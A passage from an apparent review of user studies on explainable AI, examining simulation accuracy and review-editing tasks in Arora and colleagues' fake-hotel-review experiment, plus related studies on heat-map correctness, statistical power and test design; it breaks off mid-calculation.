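Arora and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, published the study in 2022 at AAAI, a large AI conference. They recruited US workers on Mechanical Turk through a short trial with two reviews. They rejected people who guessed the model's output within five seconds, too fast to have read the review, and people who skipped the editing or ignored its rules. For the main study, they randomly assigned participants to seven groups of 25, then removed two people from one group for breaking the rules, which left 173. Two groups worked with the logistic regression and five with BERT, and each model had a control group.

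Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. Every review involved the same steps:

1. The participant read the review and guessed whether the model would output "genuine" or "fake".
2. The participant saw the model's output and its confidence. On training reviews, everyone outside the control groups also saw an explanation.
3. The participant had three minutes to edit the review so as to lower the model's confidence in that output, with live feedback.

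People saw no explanations on the test reviews, but they still got live feedback. The control groups also had live feedback throughout, so it cannot by itself account for a difference between the groups. On average, people made 7.5 edits per review and so saw the model's output on about 225 texts, far more than the 16 examples that students studied in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

The training and test reviews were interleaved, so participants saw some test reviews before they had seen all the explanations. The average test score may therefore understate what they knew by the end.

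Participants had to preserve the experience that the review described. A positive review had to stay positive, and they could not invent details such as "The staff was unfriendly". They could paraphrase and could change or remove information unrelated to the hotel. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We", which removes two of the words that Ott and colleagues had found to be signs of a fake review. The researchers discarded edits that deleted more than half of the original words or otherwise rewrote most of the review, and checked the rest by hand.

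Participants earned $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each flip. The bonuses encouraged effort on both tasks, but more on the edits, which could explain some of the difference between the guessing and editing scores.

### A linear stand-in for BERT

The researchers explained the logistic regression by highlighting words in the review according to the model's own weights. These highlights involve no approximation, because the model computes its predictions directly from those weights.

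BERT has no such list of weights. Two of the BERT groups saw highlights from LIME or integrated gradients, which are local explanations, in which the same word can receive a different score in another review. For the other two groups, Arora and colleagues made a global explanation, which describes associations that hold across many inputs.

They began by downloading about 13,700 more hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and running BERT on them. They then trained a linear model, called the student, to reproduce BERT's outputs, a technique known as knowledge distillation. Nobody needs to know which of the new reviews are genuine, because the student is trained only on BERT's outputs. The student matched BERT on 88.2% of the downloaded reviews. How impressive this is depends on how often BERT classified these reviews as genuine. If it nearly always did, a model that always output "genuine" would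 match it nearly as well.

One group saw words highlighted according to the student's weights. Another saw the same highlights and a list of 40 global cue words, the 20 with the largest weights for each class. The list appeared only with training reviews, so participants had to remember the words during the test, although people working at home could have copied them down.

The student predicts BERT well by adding up the weights of all the words in a review, which nobody can do by eye. A person who remembers ten of the cue words knows only a small part of what the student uses, but may still know enough to edit many reviews.

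An earlier study of the same kind of reviews, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), also found simple models useful for teaching people. It gave participants tutorials on spotting fake reviews, some built from examples that a model had selected and explained. Tutorials and explanations from simple models helped people more than those from deep models, even though the deep models classified the reviews more accurately. Participants judged whether reviews were fake and did not predict or edit a model's output, so the result supports using simple models for teaching but not the editing measures themselves.

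### The scores

The table gives each group's average scores. All figures are percentages, except for confidence drop, which is in percentage points.

| Model and explanation | Simulation accuracy | Flip rate, training | Flip rate, test | Confidence drop, training | Confidence drop, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logistic regression** | | | | | |
| Control group | 54.5 | 8.2 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
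| Model's own weights | 53.1 | 36.7 | 16.0 | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| **BERT** | | | | | |
| Control group | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Student's weights | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| Student's weights and cue words | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 | 29.9 | 23.6 |

Simulation accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 60.5%, and no explanation raised it significantly. The control group for BERT scored 57.1%, close to the 58% that people might get from their own judgement of the reviews.

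The editing scores varied much more. With BERT, the test flip rate was 7.7% among people who had seen LIME explanations, 12.4% in the control group and 31.6% among people who had seen the student's weights and the cue words. The five groups ranked in the same order on confidence drop. The simulation test alone would have provided no evidence that any of the explanations taught people anything.

Participants who had seen the cue words edited best, flipping more than twice as many test outputs as the control group, but their simulation accuracy was 55.7%, slightly below the control group's. This fits the argument about partial knowledge, since 40 words can be enough to change an output but not to predict it, though it does not prove the argument. It is also disputed whether a flip shows understanding or only persistence with live feedback.

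Scores from the training reviews are a weaker test, because participants could see which words to change. On training reviews, participants shown integrated gradients flipped 23.6% of outputs, against 15.0% in the control group, but on test reviews the two groups were almost level, at 13.6% and 12.4%. The highlights helped participants edit the review in front of them, but they learned little that they could use on the next one. Similarly, participants flipped 36.7% of outputs when they could see the logistic regression's weights, but 16.0% once the weights were gone, one point above the control group.

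Comparing one group's training and test scores can mislead. The control group for the logistic regression never saw an explanation, yet it flipped 8.2% of outputs in training and 15.0% in the test. Practice may account for some of this increase, or the test reviews may have been closer to the point where the output changes. It is safer to compare different groups in the same phase.

The cue words also make it harder to rank the explanation methods. No group saw a list of words compiled from LIME or integrated gradients, so the top score reflects both the student model and the list. In the fairest comparison, between the three groups that saw only highlights, the student's weights still came first, with a test flip rate of 21.3%, against 13.6% for integrated gradients and 7.7% for LIME. One plausible reason is that the student model gives a word the same weight in every review, so people have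 repeated chances to learn its effect, whereas a local explanation may highlight the word in one review and not in another.

### Where people made their edits

An editing task records what participants do with an explanation, which a prediction test cannot. Arora and colleagues counted how often people changed one of the top 20% of highlighted words in a review. If people chose words at random, about 20% of their edits would fall on these words. The actual percentages were much higher:

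| Explanation | First deletion | First substitution | All deletions | All substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression's weights | 48.5 | 43.0 | 40.4 | 41.8 |
| LIME | 56.8 | 67.2 | 39.2 | 49.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 48.1 | 50.8 | 32.4 | 45.9 |
| Student's weights | 42.5 | 47.1 | 33.9 | 42.4 |

The 20% benchmark is easy to beat because people don't edit at random. They are more likely to change "luxury" than "the", with or without a highlight. A better benchmark would be how often control participants changed the same words. Still, the pattern is strong enough to suggest that people used the highlights. They also changed highlighted words more often at first than later, as we would expect if they tried those words before their own ideas.

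Participants followed LIME's highlights more closely than any other method's, and two-thirds of their first substitutions fell on a top word. They still did no better than the control group, even while the highlights were on screen, so LIME's poor result was not caused by people ignoring the highlights. Arora and colleagues also found that edits to highlighted words reduced confidence more than edits to other words, but this advantage was smaller for LIME than for integrated gradients and the student's weights. LIME's scores estimate the effect of removing words, which may be a poor guide to the effect of replacing them, as in Hase and Bansal's review of the "bittersweet" film.

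People in the cue-word group also used the list. Cue words made up 17.1% of insertions in training and 18.2% in the test, and they appeared in 21.2% and 23.7% of deletions. These shares did not fall in the test, when the list was gone, which suggests that participants remembered at least some of it. But some cue words may be common in any hotel review, so people without the list may also have used them at times.

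Participants could succeed in this way without knowing why a word mattered. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained a similar logistic regression on the same 1,600 reviews and showed eight people its outputs with the predictive words highlighted. All eight were confused. One said, "I couldn't imagine why those words were highlighted", and others invented reasons that had nothing to do with the model. The researchers then had language models describe patterns that might explain why the words were predictive, for example that fake reviews tend to name the hotel and the city. In a separate study with 220 people, those who saw such descriptions detected fakes significantly better than those who saw only the words.

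Descriptions like these teach people about fake reviews, and an editing task tests what they know about a model. The two can conflict. A logistic regression trained on Chicago hotels has learned that "Chicago" is a sign of a fake, but it has had little chance to learn the same about "Houston". A person who understood the general pattern might delete "Houston" from a review and see almost no change in the model's confidence, while a person who had memorized the bare word list would not make that mistake. Qu and colleagues found that their word-based classifier, which had averaged an F1 score of 0.88 on Chicago reviews, scored only 0.70 on reviews from three other cities. (F1 combines the share of flagged reviews that are fake with the share of fakes that the classifier flags.)

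### How strong the statistics are

Averages from 25 people can differ by luck, because some people are better editors than others. Each person also edited many reviews, so the results are not independent of one another: 250 edited reviews from 25 people carry less information than 250 from 250 people. Arora and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each explanation with a mixed-effects regression, which in outline has the form

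$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{treatment}}\,t + u + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is a participant's result on a review, and $t$ is 1 for participants who had the explanation and 0 for the control group. The term $u$ accounts for differences between individual people or items, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining noise. The coefficient $\beta_{\text{treatment}}$ is the estimated effect of the explanation, which the table gives in percentage points with its 95% confidence interval.

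| Explanation | Simulation accuracy | Flip rate, test | Confidence drop, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression's weights | 2.3 [−2.1, 6.7] | 2.6 [−3.2, 8.4] | 2.9 [−0.2, 6.0] |
| LIME | 0.0 [−5.5, 5.4] | −4.4 [−12.5, 3.7] | −2.9 [−8.6, 2.8] |
| Integrated gradients | −1.2 [−9.9, 3.1] | 1.2 [−6.7, 9.1] | 1.0 [−4.6, 6.6] |
| Student's weights | 3.4 [−2.0, 8.8] | 7.3 [−0.8, 15.4] | 5.0 [−0.7, 10.7] |
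| Student's weights and cue words | −1.7 [−6.9, 3.6] | **18.7 [10.8, 26.6]** | **14.3 [8.7, 19.9]** |

Only the cue-word group shows a test effect whose interval excludes zero. The lower limits of its intervals are about 11 points for flip rate and 9 for confidence drop, which are large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, even allowing for the number of comparisons.

The paper makes stronger claims than this. Its text describes the gain in confidence drop from the logistic regression's weights, about 3 points, as significant at the .05 level, and its abstract presents the gain as a main finding. But the interval for this gain runs from −0.2 to 6.0, and the paper's table marks it as significant only at the .1 level. The paper also says that the student's weights helped people reduce BERT's confidence in the test, but those effects were significant only at the .1 level too.

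The conflict may come from the two methods of calculation. The paper also reports an interval for each group's average, 4.3 to 7.8 for the logistic regression's control group and 7.2 to 10.6 for the group with its weights. Treating these averages as independent gives a difference of 3.0 points with an interval of roughly 0.6 to 5.4, which excludes zero. The same calculation makes the effects of the student's weights look significant. The regression analysis is the better guide if its intervals are wider because they account for each person editing many reviews.

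Some numbers in the regression are puzzling. The estimated effect of the logistic regression's weights on simulation accuracy is +2.3 points, although the group with the weights scored 1.4 points lower than its control group. The estimate of −1.2 for integrated gradients is the only one far from the middle of its interval, which suggests a misprint. Neither problem affects the large result for the cue words, but both are reasons not to rely on the smaller results.

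The simulation result has a different weakness. Arora and colleagues pooled the guesses from training and test reviews because people always guessed before seeing a review's explanation. This prevents leakage, but the pooled score includes guesses from early in the session, the first of which each person made before seeing any explanation. If an explanation improved people's predictions steadily, from no gain on the first review to a gain of 10 points on the thirtieth, the pooled score would show a gain of only 5 points. The interval for the student's weights, −2.0 to 8.8, easily includes such a gain. The editing scores came from the test reviews alone, so the two measures did not have an equal chance of detecting learning. Comparing early guesses with late ones would show whether people were getting better at prediction.

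This also weakens the claim that the study is a stronger negative result for simulation than earlier ones. Arora and colleagues make that claim because participants could try out their own edits and watch the model respond, and because even the weights of a linear model, which researchers usually consider easy to interpret, did not help people predict it. Both improve on earlier designs, but the pooled score cannot rule out a moderate improvement by the end of the session.

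### Should editing replace prediction?

Arora and colleagues recommend that future studies consider editing tasks and their measures instead of simulation accuracy, because the editing measures showed differences between explanation methods. Their data partly support this. The gap between the cue words and the control group is clear, and the intervals for the test flip rates of LIME (4.4 to 11.3) and the student's weights (15.7 to 27.4) do not overlap, although these are the group intervals that may be too narrow. But one study of one kind of text cannot show that editing tasks are more sensitive in general.

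Experiments with a simpler system suggest that letting people act on a model and see the results can be a good way to teach them as well as test them. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), participants play a game in which they try to make a pack of aliens grow by choosing which plants to feed it. They get feedback between rounds of feeding, and some also receive counterfactual explanations, which describe a different choice that would have led to a different result. In the second experiment, everyone who received explanations could identify a plant that mattered, compared with 57% of the control group. An older experiment by Lim and colleagues found no benefit from similar explanations when people manipulated features labelled only A, B and C. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* notes that its game differs from that experiment in having a more engaging setting and repeated rounds of action and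 feedback.

*For Better or Worse* (2023), a follow-up with 161 people, found that the content of the explanation also mattered. Participants who were shown choices that would have led to better results performed best, and they could state more about how the system worked than participants who were shown choices with worse results. In this game, better performance came with more knowledge of the system, whereas Arora and colleagues' best editors were no better than others at prediction. This may be because the game is small enough that learning about one plant helps a lot in understanding the whole, while nearly all of a text classifier is still unknown after learning about one word.

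However, a task about changing the output is not always more sensitive than a prediction task. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested 271 people on a system that recommends restaurants to groups of five friends. The system chose the restaurant with the highest total rating, the highest minimum rating, or the most ratings above 3 out of 5, depending on the participant. Participants saw no explanation, a sentence stating the rule, or that sentence with a bar chart. After six practice scenarios, each person answered six questions, two each on predicting the recommendation, picking a change that would alter it, and judging whether a recommendation was correct.

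| | No explanation | Sentence | Sentence and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the recommendation | 73% | 81% | 74% |
| Picking a change that alters it | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Judging whether it is correct | 82% | 91% | 84% |

Explanations had no significant effect on the combined score (p = .23), and the questions about changes showed the smallest differences of the three types. Participants picked from prepared answers without live feedback, unlike in Arora and colleagues' editing task. They answered only two questions about changes, so each person's score on these could only be 0, 50 or 100%. The rules were also simple enough that many people could work them out from the practice scenarios without an explanation.

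Unlike a text classifier, the restaurant system also has rules that each fit in one sentence, so someone who has grasped the rule can predict every recommendation. People are therefore unlikely to have the partial knowledge that an editing task is supposed to detect. The case for editing is strongest for models with thousands of small associations, where people can learn a few useful ones long before they can predict the output. Arora and colleagues had participants guess the model's output on reviews and then edit the same reviews, which lets researchers measure both abilities without recruiting a second group.

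## When simulation accuracy shows no gain: weak explanations or a weak test?

In many experiments, people have predicted a model's output no better with explanations than without them. They may have learned nothing useful about the model from the explanations, or they may have learned something that the experiment missed because it had too few participants or tested the wrong ability. Researchers can't tell from a null result alone whether they need better explanation methods or better tests.

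To find out whether the test works, researchers can give people explanations of known quality and see whether the score follows the quality.

### Explanations of known quality

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real network's output, so Baer and colleagues used a simulated AI instead. A program drew each chart as a random walk, a line that drifts up and down by chance, and then added a peak or a valley at a random place. The simulated AI answered "Class A" for an added peak and "Class B" for an added valley. The random walk had its own peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed a heat map over the chart to know which one the program had added.

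In the group with fully correct explanations, the heat map was centred on the added feature. For the other groups, the program shifted the heat map sideways, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted region overlapped the feature. The heat maps otherwise looked alike. They stayed on screen during the test but could not reveal the answer, because they showed where the feature was, not whether it was a peak or a valley. Half of the charts belonged to each class, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

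The 200 participants, recruited online, all had at least a bachelor's degree. After the test, the researchers asked them to describe the pattern the AI used.

| Correctness of the heat map | Participants | Average simulation accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
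| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Simulation accuracy therefore does respond to the quality of an explanation, at least when people have nothing else to go on.

Baer and colleagues ran two tests on each difference between groups. The usual test asks whether the data are compatible with no difference at all. Failing it proves little, since a small study can easily miss a real difference. The second, a non-inferiority test, starts from the opposite assumption, that the less correct heat maps cost people at least 10 points of accuracy, or two extra errors in 20 trials. If the data contradict this assumption, any loss is probably smaller than 10 points. Let $d$ be the accuracy of the less correct group minus that of the more correct group, and $SE$ the standard error of this difference. The two test statistics are

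$$t_0 = \frac{d}{SE}, \qquad t_\Delta = \frac{d + 0.10}{SE}$$

Accuracy fell by 1.9 points between 70% and 55% correctness, with a standard error of about 2.6 points. Chance could easily produce this drop if there were no true loss ($t_0 = -0.7$), but a drop this small would be very unlikely if the true loss were 10 points ($t_\Delta = 3.1$).

| Comparison | Difference in points, with 95% interval | p, against no loss | p, against a loss of 10 points or more | Researchers' reading |
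|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% vs 100% | −6.6 [−14.8, 1.7] | .059 | .206 | inconclusive |
| 70% vs 100% | −14.6 [−22.2, −7.0] | .0001 | .886 | meaningful reduction |
| 55% vs 100% | −16.5 [−24.0, −9.0] | < .0001 | .956 | meaningful reduction |
| 70% vs 85% | −8.1 [−14.2, −1.9] | .006 | .267 | meaningful reduction |
| 55% vs 70% | −1.9 [−7.0, 3.2] | .232 | .001 | no meaningful difference |

Baer and colleagues suggest that once the correctness of explanations falls below a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, further errors make no difference. But the group at 70% scored only 4.4 points above chance. To do 10 points worse, the group at 55% would have had to score about 44%, which would happen only if the heat maps systematically misled people. Accuracy may have levelled off simply because it was already close to chance.

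The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive partly because scores varied more than expected. The researchers had assumed a standard deviation of 17.3 points, which would have given them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points. With the actual spread, the difference had to be about 10.4 points for the same chance of detection.

### Good predictors who named the wrong rule

The spread was widest among people with perfect explanations because they fell into two clusters. Twenty-three of the 51 predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs correctly, which would happen about once in 170 attempts by random guessing. Most of the others stayed near chance. In the groups whose explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct explanations reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

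An average can hide a large gain among a minority of readers. If an explanation raises accuracy by 35 points for a fifth of its readers and does nothing for the rest, the average rises by only 7 points, which many studies are too small to detect.

When asked what pattern the AI used, 12 of the 23 good predictors with perfect explanations correctly named local peaks and valleys. Nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have learned which shapes went with which class without being able to describe them. Others may have learned to use the heat map without forming a correct idea of the AI's rule.

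Conversely, in the group at 85%, nine of the 17 people who named the right pattern scored below 80%. These nine may have known what to look for and still been misdirected by the heat map, so a low score doesn't prove that a participant learned nothing. However, the researchers also warn that they could have given too much credit for a brief mention of "peaks".

The experiment had no group without explanations, so we cannot tell whether the least correct heat maps were merely useless or drew people's attention away from the right place.

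### How large a gain could a study detect?

A power analysis calculates how likely a study is to detect an effect of a given size, so researchers can use it to estimate in advance how many participants they need. Few report doing one. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 papers with user studies of explanations. Of the 126 that were purely quantitative, 111 (88.1%) reported no power analysis.

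The hotel-review study by Arora and colleagues shows why this matters. Each group had 25 people who made 30 guesses, or 750 guesses in all. With BERT, the control group matched the model about 57% of the time. If every guess were independent, the standard error of a difference between two groups would be

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.57 \times 0.43}{750}} \approx 0.026$$

or 2.6 points. To have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level, a true gain must be about 2.8 times the standard error. The study therefore needed explanations that raised simulation accuracy by about 7 points.

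As with the edits, however, guesses by the same person are not independent. If $m$ is the number of guesses per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between guesses by the same person, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Baer and colleagues' standard deviations indicate how large $\rho$ can be. In the group at 70%, independent guesses would have produced a standard deviation of 11.1 points. The actual one was 13.1, which implies a $\rho$ of about 0.02. In the group with perfect explanations, the corresponding figures were 10.3 and 23.7, which implies a $\rho$ of about 0.22.

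With a $\rho$ of 0.02, the hotel-review study would have needed a gain of about 9 points. It would have needed about 15 if an explanation had divided its readers as sharply as the perfect heat maps did while the control group remained uniform. The benefit of an explanation is especially hard to detect when it works very well for some people and not at all for others.

Guesses also cluster by item. All of Arora and colleagues' participants saw the same 20 training reviews, and each of five cohorts shared its own set of ten test reviews, so the 750 guesses in a group concerned only 70 different reviews. If an explanation happens to suit those reviews, detecting the problem requires more reviews, not more participants.

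Arora and colleagues' regression gives each cohort its own baseline but has no term for individual people or reviews. Its intervals for simulation accuracy correspond to standard errors of about 2.8 points, hardly more than the 2.6 expected if all guesses were independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues fitted models that account for each participant's tendency to guess high or low.

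The largest estimated gain in simulation accuracy was 3.4 points, for people who saw the student model's weights. The interval ran from −2.0 to 8.8, which is compatible with a small loss and with a rise from 57% to nearly 66%. If the true gain were 3.4 points, a study of this size would find a significant result only about one time in four. Detecting that gain with 80% power would take about 110 people per group if guesses were independent, and about 175 with a $\rho$ of 0.02. At the rate Arora and colleagues paid, testing a single explanation with two groups of 175 would cost about $8,000, twice the budget of their whole study.

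The same calculation for flips uses only the test reviews, which gives 250 edits per group. The control flip rate was 12.4%, so the standard error is about 2.9 points. The study therefore needed a gain of about 8 points, or 9 after allowing for the greater variance of a higher flip rate. The interval from the regression implies that it needed about 11 points. The cue words raised the flip rate by an estimated 18.7 points, well above all three figures.

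So a lack of precision does not explain why the study found an effect of the cue words on flips but not on guesses. In percentage points, the study could detect smaller differences in simulation accuracy than in flip rate. If the cue words had raised simulation accuracy by even half as much as they raised the flip rate, the study would have had more than an 80% chance of detecting it. The interval for their effect on simulation accuracy has an upper limit of 3.6 points. Because the score pools early and late guesses, the gain by the end of the session could have been somewhat larger than that, but it seems unlikely to have been as large as the gain in flips.

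The wide intervals in Hase and Bansal's study mean that it would have needed gains of roughly 11 to 19 points.

### Chance levels and prior beliefs

Even a precise score has to be compared with the right baseline. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), 280 people tried to predict the behavior of a model that answers questions about images, such as "What color is the umbrella?" Some predicted whether it would answer correctly, while others predicted its exact answer from 1,000 possible answers.

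| Strategy or group | Will the model be right? | What will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the most common response | 58.3% | 13.4% |
| Always give the most common answer to that question | – | 31.4% |
| People without feedback in training | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People with feedback in training | 75.8% | 51.1% |

A score of 60% on the first task would therefore show almost no learning, while 51% on the second shows that people had learned a lot. Feedback on 50 training images raised scores on new images by about 13 and 30 points. For example, people learned that the model usually answers "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the image shows.

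Explanations did not significantly increase these gains. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried heat maps of the image regions and question words that the model attended to, Grad-CAM heat maps, and bars showing the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, without naming the answers. One set of groups saw explanations in both training and the test, another only in the test, and a third only in training. None of these arrangements helped, so forgetting cannot fully explain the lack of improvement.

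This null result is more informative than most because the large effect of feedback shows that the test could detect learning. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), an earlier version of the study, also gives a small hint that the test is sensitive. On a shorter version of the first task, without feedback, a researcher who worked on such models scored 80%, while a computer-vision researcher who didn't work on them scored 60%.

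There is also evidence that some of the explanations contained little useful information. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the model's failures from its five highest confidence scores, and it reached only 61.4%, about 3 points better than always answering "correct". A network that received the model's confidence in all 1,000 answers reached 81%, so the full set of scores contained useful information, but very little of it was in the bars that people saw. Heat maps also tend to make people see patterns that aren't there. When the researchers piloted the tasks on themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns".

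People's prior beliefs about a task can have a similar effect to a high chance level. Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (2023), in *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, used a model that checks whether an Amazon review is about the product, here chocolate bars. The 241 participants took a forward test modelled on Hase and Bansal's. They studied 20 examples and predicted the model's output for ten new reviews before and after seeing explanations, which were hidden during the predictions.

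| Explanation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of words common in normal reviews | 76.2% | 72.8% | −3.4 [−6.2, −0.6] |
| SHAP, an attribution method | 72.4% | 71.9% | −0.5 [−3.4, 2.4] |
| Text written by GPT-3 | 69.7% | 70.1% | +0.4 [−2.8, 3.6] |

The intervals, calculated here from the reported standard deviations and group sizes, are much narrower than those for the hotel reviews because more people took part and each served as their own control. They make a useful gain on these ten reviews unlikely.

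Either the test or the explanations could account for the lack of gain. Anyone can judge whether a review is about chocolate, and people predicted the model correctly 70% to 76% of the time before they saw any explanation. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues suspect that some participants kept using their own judgement despite repeated reminders to predict the model. Two of the explanations were also poor guides to the model. GPT-3, an early language model, generated a plausible reason from only the review and its classification, without access to the classifier. The word list came from counting words in reviews that the classifier had accepted, not from examining how it worked. The small loss with the word list could be due to fatigue, since no group repeated the test without explanations.

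Researchers could check for such problems before running a study. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes a way to estimate how much an explanation could add to what people can already do on a task. For an existing study of sentiment classification, the method showed that nearly all of the explanations added little to what people already knew, so it would have predicted that the explanations would not help. In a study of deception detection, the explanations did have something to add, and people's performance improved. Both studies concerned people's own decisions, not their predictions of a model, but the same check would suit simulation tests.

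### The mix of model errors

Explanations can improve predictions of one kind of output and worsen predictions of another, so the overall score depends on how many of each a test contains. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021), 160 people predicted which of two labels a network would give to an image. The test included ordinary images that the network classified correctly, ordinary images that it got wrong, and natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that people find easy but the network confidently misclassifies. Explanations stayed visible during the test.

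Converting the coefficients of the researchers' regression into probabilities for a typical participant and image category gives the following rates of correct prediction:

| Kind of image | No explanation | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, network wrong | 26% | 49% |
| Ordinary, network wrong | 27% | 44% |
| Ordinary, network right | 97% | 95% |

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the network's output would match what they saw. Heat maps weakened this assumption, presumably because they sometimes highlighted odd parts of the image. People still predicted fewer than half of the network's errors, but they were not just guessing more, since they continued to predict nearly all of its correct outputs.

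In a test with equal numbers of the three kinds, these rates imply an average gain of about 12 points. In a test with only ordinary images, of which the network misclassified 5%, the same heat maps would produce a loss of nearly 2 points. They would produce neither a gain nor a loss if the network misclassified about 14% of those images. Two researchers studying the same explanation and network could therefore find opposite effects, one a gain and the other a loss.

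Folke and colleagues also tested explanations made of four example images, chosen so that a simulated learner would infer the network's answer. This selection method made leakage more likely, yet the examples helped much less than heat maps on adversarial images and did more harm on correctly classified ones.

Hase and Bansal balanced correct and incorrect outputs in their test. This gives more weight to errors, where explanations can help most, so a gain on a balanced test may disappear at the model's ordinary error rate.

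### Explanations on screen during the test

Null results may also occur because participants forget what they saw in training, which is why Arora and colleagues interleaved test reviews with training reviews. Leaving explanations visible during the test removes this problem but makes a gain harder to interpret.

An experiment with pictures of shoes illustrates the difficulty. *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) tested alterfactual explanations, which change an input as much as possible without changing the model's output. For a picture of a boot, the explanation might be a boot of a different colour, which shows the viewer that colour doesn't matter. It compared them with counterfactual explanations, which make a small change that reverses the output. The 131 participants, all aged 18 to 29, predicted whether a classifier would label each of eight pictures "ankle boot"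 or "sneaker". The classifier was wrong on four of them, although it was 96.7% accurate overall.

People who saw alterfactual explanations predicted the outputs better than the control group, by an average of 0.79 standard deviations (d = 0.79). For people who also saw counterfactual explanations, the difference was d = 0.97. But neither group was significantly better than the control group at saying which features mattered to the classifier, perhaps because the control group already did well on those questions.

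Leakage could account for at least some of the gain. Mertes and colleagues trained the image generator to produce pictures resembling the class the classifier had assigned, so that the explanations would look realistic. If the classifier mistook a sneaker for a boot, the alterfactual picture would tend to look like a boot, and a participant could tell the classifier's answer just by looking at it.

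An earlier experiment had the opposite result. Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022), in *Alterfactual Explanations*, invented an AI that detected forged documents by their word count and sometimes their parchment colour, but never their age. Alterfactual explanations helped people identify which features mattered (d = 0.82) but did not significantly improve their predictions, even though people could open the explanations during the test. Both results are weak evidence. The paper reports p = .217 for the predictions, but its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about .05. The researchers also moved people who never opened an explanation into the control group, so the groups were no longer random. The degrees of freedom in a later test imply that only 45 of the 113 participants remained in the three explanation groups.

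In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiment on apartment prices, the formula also stayed on screen. The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant, so people could calculate its prediction with simple arithmetic. With eight features, the arithmetic was much harder. The advantage of the short formula and the disadvantage of the long one both appeared again when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high. These findings are among the most reliable in this literature, but they concern how easily people can use a formula in front of them.

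| Study | Model's task | Explanations visible in the test? | Effect on simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baer and colleagues | Classifying charts | Yes | Better with more correct explanations |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Pricing apartments | Yes | Better with two visible features, worse with eight |
| Folke and colleagues | Classifying images | Yes | Better on errors, worse on correct outputs |
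| Mertes and colleagues (2024) | Classifying shoes | Yes | Better |
| Mertes and colleagues (2022) | Detecting forged documents | Yes | No significant gain |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Answering questions about images | Yes in some groups, no in others | No significant gain |
| Colin and colleagues | Classifying images | No | Better on two tasks of three |
| Novoa-Paradela and colleagues | Filtering product reviews | No | No gain |
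| Arora and colleagues | Detecting fake hotel reviews | No | No significant gain |

Gains are more common when explanations stayed visible, but visibility alone does not determine the result. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no gain even with explanations on screen, while Colin and colleagues found gains on two tasks after removing them. Colin and colleagues found no gain on their third task, the foxes. This is stronger evidence against the explanations than an isolated null result would be, because they had detected the other two gains using the same procedure and groups of about the same size.

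In a pilot for a later experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accidentally found a sign of lasting learning. Participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model and its prediction for that apartment. Those who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's predictions than other participants did. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the formula and were applying it from memory, although nobody had asked them to predict the model's output. This spoiled the planned measurement, so the researchers redesigned the experiment to collect all the initial estimates before introducing the model.

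## Does a successful flip show understanding or trial and error?

A person can flip a model's output without knowing anything about the model. Someone editing a hotel review with live feedback could change a word at random, keep the change if the model's confidence falls, undo it if not, and continue until the output flips or time runs out. This is hill climbing, a search method that a simple program can carry out. Arora and colleagues' editing screen made it easy, because it displayed the drop from the latest attempt and the largest drop so far. In their example, a participant changed "looked nice" to "were nice" and the model's confidence fell by 1.3 points, which is enough reason to keep the edit without knowing why it worked.

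The objection is that flip rate measures how long people keep trying, how fast they type or how much they want the bonus. One reply is that the control group has the same feedback, time limit and bonus, so a difference between the groups must still come from the explanation. Another is that knowing one change that works is real, if partial, knowledge of the model.

### What a control group can rule out

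A rough calculation shows how much persistence would be needed to explain the hotel-review result. Suppose every attempt has the same chance $q$ of flipping the output. After $n$ attempts, the flip rate is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

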